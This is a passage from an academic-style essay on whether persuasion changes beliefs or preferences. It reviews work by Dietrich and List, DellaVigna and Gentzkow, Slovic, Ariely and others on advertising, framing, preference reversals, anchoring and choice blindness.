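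In *The kinematics of belief and desire*, Bradley (2007) treats preference change as partly a matter of judgement and of making up one's mind. If the judge makes up her mind about how much convictions matter, there may have been no fact beforehand for her to be right or wrong about. A defender of the belief-change view could answer that the fact is what she would conclude after hearing every relevant consideration. That answer assumes she would reach the same conclusion whatever the order of the speeches. If the last speaker always had an advantage, there would be no such conclusion.

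### Reasons that come and go

In *Where do preferences come from?*, Dietrich and List (2010) offer a rival account of preference change, in which people form preferences by attending to only some properties of their options. Dietrich and List call these properties motivationally salient. A stable "weighing relation" ranks combinations of properties, but the salient properties vary with the context, and preferences vary with them.

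In one of their examples, an agent choosing between cakes has a weighing relation that puts healthy above sweet. She prefers a healthy cake without sugar to a sweet, unhealthy one when both properties are salient, but prefers the sweet one when only sweetness is salient. She knows the same facts about the cakes both times. *A model of non-informational preference change*, also by Dietrich and List, describes someone who stops caring about the aspects of a choice that concern poverty and becomes preoccupied with luxury, while remembering everything he knew about poverty.

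Dietrich and List consider whether a sufficiently detailed set of outcomes could turn all such changes into learning, and doubt it for several reasons.

- A Bayesian must already have given some probability to anything she later comes to believe, so she could not have been unaware of it before.
- People sometimes guard against their own future preferences. A man fighting alcohol addiction stays out of a bar because he expects the wine to tempt him once he is inside. If his preferences changed only because he learned things, he would have no reason to fear the better-informed choice he would make there.
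- Preferences can switch back and forth as the context changes, whereas information accumulates. Each reversal would need fresh evidence, and the list of possible outcomes would become enormous.
- Someone who held beliefs and preferences over all those outcomes would need implausible mental powers. The theory would keep tastes simple by making the person very complicated.

The man outside the bar is probably the hardest case for the belief explanation. Stigler and Becker could still say that entering the bar raises the cost of staying sober, but that attributes the change to price rather than belief.

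The weighing relation in Dietrich and List's framework never changes, and they accept that one could read it as a stable preference over options as the agent perceives them. Strohmaier and Messerli conclude that the framework does not describe fundamental preference change. They add that it cannot represent a student who at first always counts mathematics against a course but later comes to love mathematics, because her weighing relation would have to change.

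For a theory of persuasion, though, it matters more whether the thing a message changes obeys Bayes' rule than whether something deep inside the receiver stays fixed. A baker who talks only about sweetness can sell more sweet cakes without giving customers any evidence. He can make sweetness more salient to some customers without making it less salient to others. Even if the weighing relation never changed, a model that tracked only beliefs would miss this influence.

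### Fixed tastes as a discipline

Critics have long suspected that Stigler and Becker only relabel changes of taste. An essay in Mises Daily, published by the free-market Mises Institute, says they "define changes in taste out of existence" by calling them changes in consumption capital, their term for accumulated skill. *Reflections on the Cultivation of Taste* gives this criticism some support. It also finds that consumption grows with cultivation when the underlying demand is elastic, which is close to the prediction from the music example. But the paper describes the process as a change of taste, so data that confirmed the prediction would not favour either description.

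Stigler and Becker defend the assumption of fixed tastes by arguing that it constrains economists' explanations. An economist who can invoke a change of taste whenever a prediction fails has, in their words, "endless degrees of freedom". Explanations based on price and income must be consistent with the rule that people buy less of something when its price rises, so evidence can refute them. For instance, their account of heroin implies that a tax on a harmfully addictive good will do little to reduce addicts' use of it.

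The demand for red meat shows why this worry is reasonable. Many people believed that health concerns had turned consumers against red meat, and some statistical studies seemed to support this. Chalfant and Alston (1987), in *Accounting for Changes in Tastes*, warn that such studies can easily find a change in taste where none occurred, because the researcher chose the wrong form for the demand equations.

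But economists can also use data to constrain claims about changes in taste. In *Prices versus Preferences*, Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2014) developed a method for finding the smallest change in tastes that would make a household's purchases consistent with rational choice. They used it to study how much of the fall in tobacco consumption came from higher prices and how much from changed tastes. A different test, in *An Application of a Dynamic Cost-of-Living Index to the Evaluation of Changes*, provides some evidence that tastes changed during the 1960s, though Chalfant and Alston's warning applies to this kind of evidence.

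Dietrich and List also show that their theory is falsifiable. For example, if at most three properties can be salient at once, a person can sort her options into no more than eight groups, since each property is either present or absent. Anyone who reliably distinguished nine levels of preference in a single context would refute that version of the theory.

Explanations that rely on hidden beliefs should meet the same standard as those that rely on hidden tastes. Saying that the speech changed the judge's taste requires only one new number, w = 1.5, whereas saying that she learned what her taste was requires a probability for each value w might have had and an account of how likely the speech was to reveal each value.

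## How can experiments tell a belief effect from a preference effect?

The judge's verdicts cannot show whether the speech changed her beliefs or her utility, so an experimenter needs other evidence, such as who responds to a message, whether people avoid it, or how they bet after hearing it.

*Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009) reviews field studies of advertising, political campaigns, fund-raising and financial advice, and sorts the possible explanations into two groups. In belief-based models, a message changes behaviour by changing what the receiver believes. She may be a perfect Bayesian, or she may forget things, count the same report twice or overlook the sender's motives. Preference-based models cover every effect on behaviour that does not pass through beliefs. "Preference-based" is a wider term than "preference-changing", since the group includes Stigler and Becker's fixed-taste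 model, which DellaVigna and Gentzkow read as letting advertising enter the household's utility directly.

According to DellaVigna and Gentzkow, two predictions distinguish preference-based models from belief-based ones. Uninformative content can still change behaviour, and people may go to some expense to avoid a message. Belief-based models mostly predict that messages work best on people who are unsure of the facts.

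### Who responds to a message

Someone who already knows a product has little to learn from an advertisement for it. Ackerberg (2001), in *Empirically Distinguishing Informative and Prestige Effects of Advertising*, built a test on this idea. Advertisements that inform should mainly affect people who have never tried the brand, while advertisements that lend it prestige should affect past buyers too. Ackerberg compared households' purchases of a new yogurt, Yoplait 150, with the television commercials they had seen. Among households that had never bought the yogurt, one more commercial a week had the same effect on purchases as a 10-cent price cut. Among households that had bought it, the effect was a fifth as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Ackerberg concluded that the commercials mainly informed people. Ackerberg (2003), in *Advertising, learning, and consumer choice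 in experience good markets*, reached the same conclusion with a model of learning that allowed for both information and prestige effects.

Nobody assigned the commercials at random, so the estimates could be wrong if the advertiser chose programmes whose viewers already liked yogurt. The test also assumes that an image appeals to past buyers as strongly as to newcomers. But people who have eaten a yogurt for months may already have settled tastes, so a commercial that changed tastes would also affect mainly newcomers.

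Bayesian models also predict that a message's effect depends on what receivers know about the sender. DellaVigna and Gentzkow cite a study by Knight and Chiang in which newspaper endorsements influenced voters only when the paper backed a party it usually opposed. A reader learns little from an endorsement she could have predicted. If endorsements changed her tastes, predictable ones would presumably influence her too.

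### Content that carries no information

A shampoo maker used the slogan "We put silk in a bottle" while acknowledging that silk does nothing for the shampoo's performance. DellaVigna and Gentzkow give this as an example of advertising with no obvious information in it, but the example doesn't show that the slogan sold any shampoo. Bertrand, Karlan and colleagues (2010), in *What's Advertising Content Worth?*, measured the effect of such content directly. A South African lender mailed loan offers to 53,194 former clients and randomised both the interest rate and eight features of the letter. Of these clients, 8.5 percent applied. Each percentage point off the monthly interest rate raised that share by 0.29 percentage points, so the researchers could express each feature's effect as an equivalent cut in the rate.

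| Feature of the letter | Rise in share applying (percentage points) | Equivalent cut in monthly rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a woman instead of a man | 0.57 | 1.97 |
| One example loan instead of four | 0.68 | 2.34 |
| No particular use suggested for the loan | 0.59 | 2.03 |

These effects are large, since the lender's standard rates ran from 7.75 to 11.75 percent a month, but they are imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the photograph is about 0.06 to 1.08 percentage points, and only male clients responded to it significantly. Other features the researchers had expected to matter, such as a comparison with competitors' rates, had no detectable effect. A joint test of all the content features gave a p-value of 0.07, so the evidence that content affected applications at all is only moderate.

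DellaVigna and Gentzkow point out that seemingly uninformative content may still signal quality. They trace the idea to Phillip Nelson, who argued that heavy advertising can be evidence of a good product because it is most profitable for firms whose customers come back. Clients could have drawn inferences from the lender's letters too. Each letter with a photograph named a real employee of the same sex and race as the person pictured, so a man who saw a woman's photograph might have expected to deal with her at the branch. A single example loan might have looked like an offer made specially for the client. Bertrand and colleagues accept that their design does not formally rule out such inferences, but they think them unlikely because every client had borrowed from the lender in the previous two years and most had visited a branch within the past year.

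Randomising the letters does not remove this objection. It made the photograph unrelated to the terms of the loan, but the clients did not know that. If a client assumed that good lenders send attractive letters, it was reasonable for him to think better of a lender who sent one. An experimenter could tell recipients that the photograph was chosen at random, but this would draw attention to it and might change its effect. Bertrand and colleagues also count a letter as persuasive if it biases a client's perception of the loan, which would be a belief effect but not a Bayesian one.

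### Paying to avoid a message

A Bayesian can ignore an unwelcome argument, so she has no reason to avoid hearing it, apart from the time it takes. DellaVigna and Gentzkow give Gary Becker's example of pedestrians who cross the street to avoid a beggar. This behavior is hard to explain if the beggar can only inform them.

DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012), in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, looked for the same behaviour in a door-to-door fund-raising drive that approached 7,668 households near Chicago. Solicitors collected for a local children's hospital or an out-of-state centre for hurricane research. Some households got no warning, while others found a flyer on the doorknob the day before that gave the hour of the visit. Some of the flyers also had a box to tick if the household did not want to be disturbed. People who enjoy giving should use the flyer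 to be at home for the visit, while people who give only because they dislike saying no should use it to avoid the solicitor.

Without a flyer, about 41 percent of households opened the door. The flyers reduced that share by 9 to 25 percent, and the reductions were larger when the flyer had a box to tick. The plain flyer did not change giving, but the flyer with the box cut the share of households that gave by 28 to 42 percent. Almost all of the decrease was in gifts of $10 or less. Only one household gave by mail or online instead.

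The fall in giving appears only after the researchers control for the solicitor, the day and the neighbourhood. In the raw figures, 7.9 percent of households gave to the hospital when the flyer had a box, compared with 6.8 percent with no flyer. The researchers had good reason to add these controls, because they did not run every treatment in every period.

The flyer might also have made the charity look worse. DellaVigna and colleagues reply that this would explain why fewer people opened the door and gave, but not why only small gifts became less common.

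Even if social pressure is the right explanation, the experiment does not show that anyone's tastes changed. In the model that DellaVigna and colleagues fit to their data, each household has fixed preferences and correctly foresees how it will respond to pressure. The solicitor makes it unpleasant to refuse, which is closer to an incentive than to a new liking for the charity. They estimate that refusing is equivalent to losing $3.80 when the solicitor is collecting for the hospital and $1.40 when the solicitor is collecting for the research centre.

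People may also avoid messages that only give them information. The seminar speaker with typos in the slides would pay not to hear about them. And someone has no reason to avoid a message that will change her tastes if she doesn't expect the change or would welcome it. Avoidance is therefore good evidence against the simplest belief-based model but poor evidence that a message changes preferences.

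### Asking people to bet

A more direct approach is to measure beliefs separately from the choice they are supposed to explain. Suppose an experimenter asks the judge for her probability of guilt, r, and later pays her 10 × [1 − (x − r)²] dollars, where x is 1 if the defendant turns out to be guilty and 0 if not. If her true belief is p, her expected payment is

10 × [1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²],

which is highest when r = p. With a belief of 0.3, she expects $7.90 from reporting 0.3 and $7.50 from reporting 0.5. Economists call a payment rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

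Her reported probability shows whether the speech changed her belief, her utility or both, which her verdicts alone could not show. If she still reports 0.30 after the speech, it changed only her utility. If she reports 9/23, or about 0.39, it changed only her belief. If she reports 0.35, it changed both, and w must be about 1.2 to fit her verdicts.

This method still needs an assumption about utility, but a weaker one than before, which is that the judge values a dollar equally whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. If the speech made money worth 1.5 times as much to her when he is guilty, she would report 9/23 while still believing 0.30, and the bet, like the verdict, could not distinguish a change in belief from a change in preference. But a speech about victims is much more likely to change how she feels about convictions than how much she values ten dollars.

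A greater difficulty is knowing which beliefs to ask about. The speech might have convinced her that acquitted defendants usually commit further crimes, without changing how likely she thought it was that the defendant was guilty. She would then convict more readily because of a belief that the experimenter never measured.

### Do beliefs move in a predictable direction?

Bayes plausibility provides another test, because a Bayesian cannot expect a message to raise or lower her probability on average. An experimenter can ask people for probabilities before and after messages across many cases and check whether the average change is zero.

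The average must cover both guilty and innocent defendants in their true proportions. In the prosecutor's original investigation, the judge's belief always rises from 0.3 to 0.5 when the defendant is guilty. When he is innocent, her belief rises to 0.5 with probability 3/7 and falls to 0 otherwise, for an average of about 0.21. Over all defendants, the average is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.21, or 0.3. An experimenter who tested her only on guilty defendants would see her belief rise every time and wrongly conclude that she was biased.

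The same mistake is easy to make outside the laboratory. If most people overestimate unemployment, telling them the true rate will lower most people's estimates without violating Bayes' rule, because the rule only requires each person's posteriors to average to the prior under that person's own probabilities. The experimenter could instead ask people what they expect to believe after hearing the message, since a Bayesian's expected later belief equals her current belief.

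Comparing two groups also helps, because both should start with the same average prior. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe an experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) in which participants earned money for accurately guessing the number of coins in a jar. They saw the jar only from a distance and relied on advisers who could inspect it closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, others when it was high, and everyone knew which scheme applied. The advisers' pay carries no information about the number of coins, so Bayesian guesses should have averaged the same under both schemes. Participants' actual guesses averaged 28 percent higher when advisers profited from high guesses.

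The participants had apparently not discounted the biased advice enough. This was still a belief effect, since participants under both schemes had the same reason to want an accurate guess. Some investors seem to make a similar mistake. DellaVigna and Gentzkow report that small investors bought shares on the advice of analysts whose banks did business with the company, while large institutions ignored that advice. When beliefs shift in a predictable direction, people are not updating as Bayesians, but their preferences may not have changed.

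The same reasoning predicts that an informative advertisement will put some people off. *Advertising, the matchmaker* (Anand and Shachar, 2011) estimates a model of television viewing in which an advertisement can make a viewer less likely to watch a show, because she may learn that it does not suit her. An advertisement that only made viewers like the show more would not have this effect.

### Changing the name of a game

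In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The game's name doesn't change the payoffs, but Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2012), in *Social framing effects*, found more cooperation when they called it the Community Game than when they called it the Stock Market Game. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023) puts the difference at 18.5 percentage points, among 448 subjects. It also lists ten other experiments with such labels, with reported effects ranging from 34.6 points more cooperation under a community label to 8.9 points less.

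The name might make players want to cooperate, or it might make them expect the other player to cooperate, which matters to anyone who will cooperate only if the other does. Ellingsen and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with two variants of the game. In one, only one player controlled her action, so she didn't have to predict the other player's decision. In the other, the players moved in turn, so the second could see what the first had done. The effect of the name vanished in both. If the name had simply made players want to cooperate, its effect should have survived. Ellingsen and colleagues conclude that the name helped players coordinate by changing their beliefs about each other.

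These results count against an unconditional desire to cooperate, but a more specific preference could also disappear in these variants. The word "community" might make someone value doing her share in a joint effort, and there is no joint effort if the other player has no choice. In the sequential game, seeing what the other player did might matter so much that the name no longer makes a difference.

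In a dictator game, one person divides a sum of money and the other has no say. Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues (2011), in *Do People Care about Social Context?*, argue that a label can affect behaviour in this game only through preferences, and they found no effect. But the person dividing the money still has beliefs about what other people consider fair. Chang, Chen and Krupka (2019), in *Rhetoric matters*, found that the wording of a dictator game evokes norms, which influence choices. Bergh and Wichardt (2022), in *Mine or Ours*, found that small changes to the instructions altered both how generous a gift seemed and how much people gave. Wording can therefore affect giving even when only one person chooses, and it may do so by changing that person's beliefs about what others would approve of.

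*Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) reports an experiment in which players took turns contributing over several rounds. They contributed more when the game was called the Wall Street game than the Community game, the opposite of the usual result. The difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for what players expected of others and what they thought others expected of them. The researchers conclude that labels affect beliefs rather than preferences.

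However, controlling for beliefs in a repeated game can hide a preference effect. Suppose a label doesn't change expectations at first but makes every player want to give two points more. Players see the larger contributions and expect more in the next round. Expectations now differ between the two labels, so controlling for them statistically will make an effect that began with preferences look like an effect of beliefs.

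The 2023 experiment measured beliefs and preferences separately. It had 188 subjects in Zurich and used four labels: Community, Wall Street, Environment and a neutral one. Subjects played in groups of four, and each had 20 points. They could put any number of them into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. A contributor therefore got back only 0.4 points for each point she put in. Subjects also earned money for accurately predicting what the others would contribute.

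When they played once, neither contributions nor predictions differed significantly between labels. They then played ten more rounds, with new groups each time:

| | Community | Wall Street |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted contribution of others, round 1 | 11.0 | 11.2 |
| Own contribution, round 1 | 11.8 | 10.5 |
| Predicted contribution of others, ten-round average | 11.9 | 9.0 |
| Own contribution, ten-round average | 11.2 | 7.4 |

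First-round predictions were almost the same across labels, so the Community label did not work by raising expectations at the start. Predictions diverged only as players saw the results of earlier rounds, so the gap in contributions could have caused this difference. The researchers suggest that the label encouraged people who were already prosocial to act on that preference. But they ran only two sessions for each label, and players mixed within sessions, so one unusually cooperative session could account for much of the gap in contributions.

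The most direct evidence about preferences comes from another part of the experiment, in which subjects stated how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20. Their beliefs about the others could not affect these answers, because each question specified what the others would do. Subjects under the Wall Street label offered more than those under the Community label (p = 0.041), and no other pair of labels differed significantly. This is weak evidence of a preference effect, since it is one significant result among six comparisons, and it goes against the idea that the word "community" makes people more willing to cooperate.

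## Do people have settled preferences to begin with?

Researchers who test whether a message changed someone's preferences assume that she had some before it arrived. Many psychologists think that people often have none. A person choosing between two jobs, or putting a price on cleaner air, may have no answer stored in memory and instead work one out on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Psychologists call the result a constructed preference.

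Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, introduces the idea with a story from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, and another calls them as they are. The third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thinks the evidence on preferences favours the third umpire's view. He and Sarah Lichtenstein built much of that evidence from experiments with gambles, while John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson studied how people construct their preferences. Their "adaptive decision maker" picks a method to suit the task, such as going by the most important feature, ignoring whatever the options have in common, or starting from a given number and adjusting it.

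The theory covers only some preferences. Slovic applies it to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, and Bettman and Payne accept that people have firm preferences about some things.

A constructed preference differs from both a noisy preference and a changed taste. Suppose w is the value a judge puts on convicting a guilty defendant. If w is 1 but she makes random mistakes, an observer could average out the mistakes over enough trials. If a speech changes her taste, w has one value before the speech and another after it. If she constructs w, it has no value until something makes her think about it. Averaging over many trials would reveal only the value that one way of asking tends to produce.

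### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic ran one of their experiments on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas. Players chose between two bets and later gave the lowest price at which they would sell each one. A chip was worth 25 cents, and the two bets had the same average value:

| | Win | Lose | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P bet | 11/12 chance of 12 chips | 1/12 chance of 24 chips | +9 chips |
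| $ bet | 2/12 chance of 79 chips | 10/12 chance of 5 chips | +9 chips |

About half the players chose each bet, but 88 percent put a higher price on the $ bet, including 87 percent of those who had chosen the P bet. Choosing one bet but pricing the other higher is called a preference reversal. It violates procedure invariance, the principle that two equivalent ways of asking for a preference should give the same ranking.

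A person who sticks to such answers can lose money without playing either bet. Suppose she prices the $ bet at 12 chips and the P bet at 8, but would rather have the P bet. An experimenter sells her the $ bet for 12 chips, trades her the P bet for it, and buys the P bet back for 8. She again holds neither bet and has lost 4 chips.

Simple carelessness does not explain these results. Since the bets were equally popular, random mistakes should have caused reversals in both directions at similar rates. But for the overall figure to reach 88 percent, about 89 percent of those who chose the $ bet must also have priced it higher, so at most about 11 percent of them reversed the other way. More complex kinds of randomness might still contribute. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) study reversals using probabilistic preferences, which let a person's ranking of two options vary from one occasion to the next,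 and Collins and James (2015) attribute reversals to a combination of noise and how the question is asked.

Economists at first suspected that the psychologists had run bad experiments. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) described their own experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". According to Slovic, they began with thirteen possible flaws, including that people might have behaved oddly because psychologists were running the sessions. They paid people according to their decisions, let them say they were indifferent, controlled for the order of the tasks and checked whether people were bargaining when they named a price, but the reversals remained. Later economists raised the stakes, and one put the money on a desk in front of each participant, which lowered the rate of reversals somewhat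 but did not eliminate them.

Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman then looked for the cause by adding another choice. Suppose a person prefers the P bet but prices it at $4 and the $ bet at $6. The experimenters offer her a choice between $5 in cash and each bet. If she takes the $5 over the $ bet, she priced that bet higher than her choices support. If she prefers the $ bet to $5 and $5 to the P bet, her choices are circular, because she also prefers the P bet to the $ bet. Nearly two-thirds of reversals came from overpricing the $ bet, and only 10 percent involved circular choices. Slovic adds that "overpricing" describes a mismatch between the price and the choice, and does not make the choice the true preference.

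Slovic favours the explanation that a question about dollars makes people give more weight to dollars. When the researchers replaced cash with non-cash prizes such as a week's cinema pass, the rate of preference reversals fell from 41 to 24 percent. Reversals also occur without risk. When people were offered $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, 74 percent chose the earlier payment, yet 75 percent put a higher price on the later one.

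People's answers can depend even more on how they are asked when the choice involves lives and money. In one problem, a highway safety programme saved more lives than its rival but cost more for each life saved. When asked to choose, 67 percent of people picked the programme that saved more lives. Other people saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two programmes equally good. Their answers implied that only 4 percent would have picked the programme that saved more lives.

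Preference reversals weaken under some conditions. Slovic reports that two research teams finally eliminated them in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, but Collins and James describe the result of one of those teams, Cox and Grether, as only a reduction.

### Prices built on a social security number

A person who prices bets badly may still know what she would pay for a box of chocolates. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec tested this in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003) with 55 business students and six products with an average retail price of about $70. Each student first said whether she would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of her social security number, and then stated the most she would pay for it. The researchers sold some of the products using a procedure that rewards honest answers.

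| Average stated value | Lowest fifth of numbers | Highest fifth of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

The students did agree about rankings, with more than 95 percent valuing the keyboard above the trackball. Ariely and colleagues suggest that a buyer starts with a range of acceptable prices, perhaps $5 to $30 for an ordinary wine, and finds it harder to judge prices inside that range than outside it. Once she has accepted or rejected a price inside the range, she keeps later answers consistent with that decision. An economist who saw only those later answers would find a well-behaved demand curve and might mistake it for a settled preference.

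In the other experiments, people heard an unpleasant noise through headphones and named the payment they would need to hear it again. They had just heard it, so they had little left to learn about it. Those who had first considered a payment of 50 cents asked for 60 cents on average, while those who had first considered 10 cents asked for 40. The gap did not shrink over nine rounds. When groups of six to eight people bid against each other, bids within a group moved closer together, but groups that had started from a high number did not converge with groups that had started from a low one.

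The starting number seems to have changed the price people put on the noise without changing how much they disliked it. In one experiment, participants also ranked five minutes of the noise against other annoyances. Whatever number they had started from, they ranked it on average just below missing a bus by a few seconds. They apparently knew how bad the noise was but not what that was worth in dollars. In other work, people may not have known even that much. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, report cases in which people who had sampled an experience had no prior sense of whether it was good or bad.

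Later studies have made the anchoring result look less general. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020), in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, gave 316 people a bottle of wine each and had them roll a ten-sided die twice to produce a price between €0 and €9.90. They said whether they would sell at that price, then gave their lowest selling price. Those with high rolls asked for €6.07 on average and those with low rolls for €5.79, a statistically insignificant difference. The sample was large enough that an effect like the original one would almost certainly have shown up.

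Ioannidis and colleagues also reviewed other experiments with real payments. Anchors had an effect when people might have thought the number meant something, but not when it was plainly random. The evidence on plainly random numbers came from only two papers, including their own. Even a social security number may not seem random to everyone, since about a third of participants in one earlier study said they had thought it was informative. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a much larger review covering 2,601 effect sizes from judgments of all kinds, finds a large effect overall but smaller or null effects with random numbers or with incentives.

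Data Colada, a blog about research methods, defends the original finding. It analysed the p-values in the 2003 paper and found no sign that selective reporting had produced them, and it describes successful repetitions of the social security experiment with students. So the effect is probably real under the original conditions, and the main dispute is about its cause. If people take the number as a hint about what the product is worth, anchoring is a mistaken belief and is weak evidence about whether they have preferences.

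One of the 2003 experiments counts against that explanation. It exposed 44 students to three starting prices, each paired with a different noise. Half saw 10, 50 and then 90 cents, and the other half saw the same prices in reverse. A Bayesian who took the prices as hints would hold the same beliefs after seeing all three, whatever their order. But for the last noise, the students who had started with 10 cents asked for 45 cents, and those who had started with 90 cents asked for 63. The first price mattered more than the most recent one, as it would if people based later answers on their first. A student might also have taken the first price as a hint and then simply tried to be consistent, so the experiment does not fully rule out an explanation based on beliefs.

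### Defending a choice one did not make

If a preference is a stored fact, people should notice when they receive the option they rejected. Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, asked shoppers to choose between two jams or two teas, secretly switched the contents of the containers, and then asked the shoppers to sample their choice again and explain it. Most switches went unnoticed, a failure called choice blindness. Participants detected no more than a third of them, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

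Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, tested whether people later choose an option they had rejected if it is presented to them as their own choice. Participants picked the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter sometimes used a card trick to hand them the other one. When participants saw the same pairs again, they chose the face they had originally rejected more often than they would have without the swap, and rated it as more attractive.

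Choice blindness can occur without much change in preference. In *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, which covers investments and pensions, 62 percent of the responses from people who missed a switch still followed their initial preferences, and only 20 percent implied a significant change. A shopper who misses a switch may also just not remember the jam she chose very well. If she believes she picked the jar in front of her, she can reasonably infer that she liked it. Her new preference would then come from a false belief about her own past.

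An honest sender in Bayesian persuasion could not lead the receiver to that inference. The receiver knows how the sender generates the messages, so she would know that some of the jars had been switched. The card trick works only because participants are not told about the switch.

### Discovered and inherent preferences

Plott, who in 1979 had failed to make the reversals disappear, later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis. On this view, people have consistent preferences but discover them only through practice, feedback and real stakes. Their first answers in a laboratory are impulsive, so economists should not expect those answers to be consistent. The markets that reduced reversals fit this account well.

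These results also fit another explanation. Someone who loses money each time her prices contradict her choices has good reason to make them agree, whether or not she had a preference to discover. A better test is whether people who start with different prices end up with similar ones, as they should if they are discovering preferences they already had. The noise experiments count against discovery, because the gap between people who started with high prices and those who started with low ones persisted through both repetition and competition.

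In the wine experiment, trading brought valuations closer together. The average gap between a participant's valuation and her trading group's average fell from €2.06 to €1.64. But moving towards the people she happened to trade with doesn't mean she found her own taste. Ioannidis and colleagues note that she may have been using the other group members' bids to estimate the shop price.

The marketing scholar Itamar Simonson argues that researchers have exaggerated how much people construct their preferences. *The Synthesis of Preference* (Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift, 2008) sets out this criticism and largely accepts it. According to the criticism, psychologists make their names with surprising effects and design experiments to produce them, but few check whether the effects last or appear outside the laboratory. Simonson argues that people also have inherent preferences, stable dispositions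 that exist before anyone tests them. Simonson's example was an unexpected liking for a particular pillow. Kivetz and colleagues add the example of a child who has never eaten chocolate but prefers it to broccoli at the first taste, because the child is already disposed to like sweet food.

They also point out that many demonstrations that preferences are constructed depend on inherent preferences. In the compromise effect, people choose an option more often when it is the middle one on offer. A shopper can see that a camera is in the middle only if she already ranks cameras by price and quality.

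Kivetz and colleagues want a synthesis in which each choice combines a stable part and a constructed part. They cite a formula by Tversky and Simonson:

V(x, S) = v(x) + θ·g(x, S),

where x is an option, S is the set of options on offer, v is the stable value, g is what the context adds, and θ is the weight of that addition. Suppose a buyer's stable values are 10 for a small camera and 8 for a large one, and that putting a still larger camera on the shelf adds 4 to the large one by making it the middle option. If θ is 0.25, the large camera is worth 9 and she buys the small one. If θ is 0.75, it is worth 11 and she buys it.

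In this synthesis, the stable part may change slowly, and a passing influence may have a lasting effect on it. Kivetz and colleagues also admit that it is hard to test whether an inherent or a constructed preference caused a particular choice. For example, someone who constructs the same preference in the same shop every week will appear to have had a stable one all along.

Some mixture of this kind fits the experiments better than either extreme does. People mostly knew which keyboard or wine was better, and that more noise was worse. They were much less sure how much money offsets ten minutes of noise, or how much a government should spend to save a life. The judge's w is a similar trade-off. She surely knows that she wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, but she may never have settled how much one matters compared with the other.

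### Three kinds of unsettled receiver

A judge who cannot state her w might be in any of three positions, and information design handles them very differently.

The judge might have a fixed taste w that she does not know. Information design can represent her completely by treating her taste as one more uncertain fact. The prosecutor then gains nothing on average by teaching her about it.

The judge's preferences might instead be incomplete, so that for some pairs of options she neither prefers one nor is indifferent. Slovic quotes the psychologist David Krantz, who suggests that people with many incommensurable goals may have only a partial ordering and nothing to maximise. Economists often model such a person with a set of utility functions, and assume that she prefers one action to another only when it has higher expected utility under every function in the set. Suppose the judge's set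 contains every w from 0.5 to 1.5. She then prefers to convict when the probability of guilt is above 2/3, and to acquit when it is below 0.4. Between those values she prefers neither verdict, but she isn't indifferent, since an indifferent judge would convict as soon as the evidence became slightly stronger.

Information design can represent this judge once the modeller adds a rule for what she does when she is undecided. If she acquits whenever she is undecided, she behaves like a judge with w = 0.5, and the prosecutor can get 45 percent of defendants convicted. If she convicts whenever she is undecided, he can get 75 percent convicted. But if the prosecutor's tone of voice decides the undecided cases, her posterior no longer predicts her verdict, and the standard model fails even though her set of utility functions has not changed.

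Finally, the exchange itself might produce the judge's w. If the prosecutor knows which value each speech would produce, he can still calculate his best policy with the methods for choosing among speeches with known effects. He cannot get those values from information design, which takes the receiver's utility function as given. One of the main results of information design, that information does not harm the receiver on average, also no longer applies. It compares outcomes under the utility function the receiver had before the message, and this judge had no particular w then.

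The order of the messages may also matter. Suppose a speech about victims would give the judge a w of 1.5 and a speech about wrongful imprisonment would give her 0.5, and that whichever she hears first fixes the value, as the first price seemed to do with the noises. The prosecutor can then get 75 percent of defendants convicted if he speaks first, but only 45 percent if the defence does. She hears the same two speeches either way, so a model of this judge has to include their order as well as her beliefs.

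## How do theorists model two descriptions of the same option?

Wording can change a choice even when the facts stay the same. The best-known example is the disease problem in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). Students imagined that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease that threatened to kill 600 people, and chose between two programmes. One group of 152 read that Program A would save 200 people, while Program B offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group of 155 read the same outcomes described as deaths. Under Program C, 400 people would die, while Program D offered a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

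| Wording | Chose the sure programme | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (A or B) | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths (C or D) | 22% | 78% |

If 200 of the 600 people live, the other 400 die, so A and C are the same programme, as are B and D. If the two groups were alike, at least half the students would have chosen differently had they read the other version.

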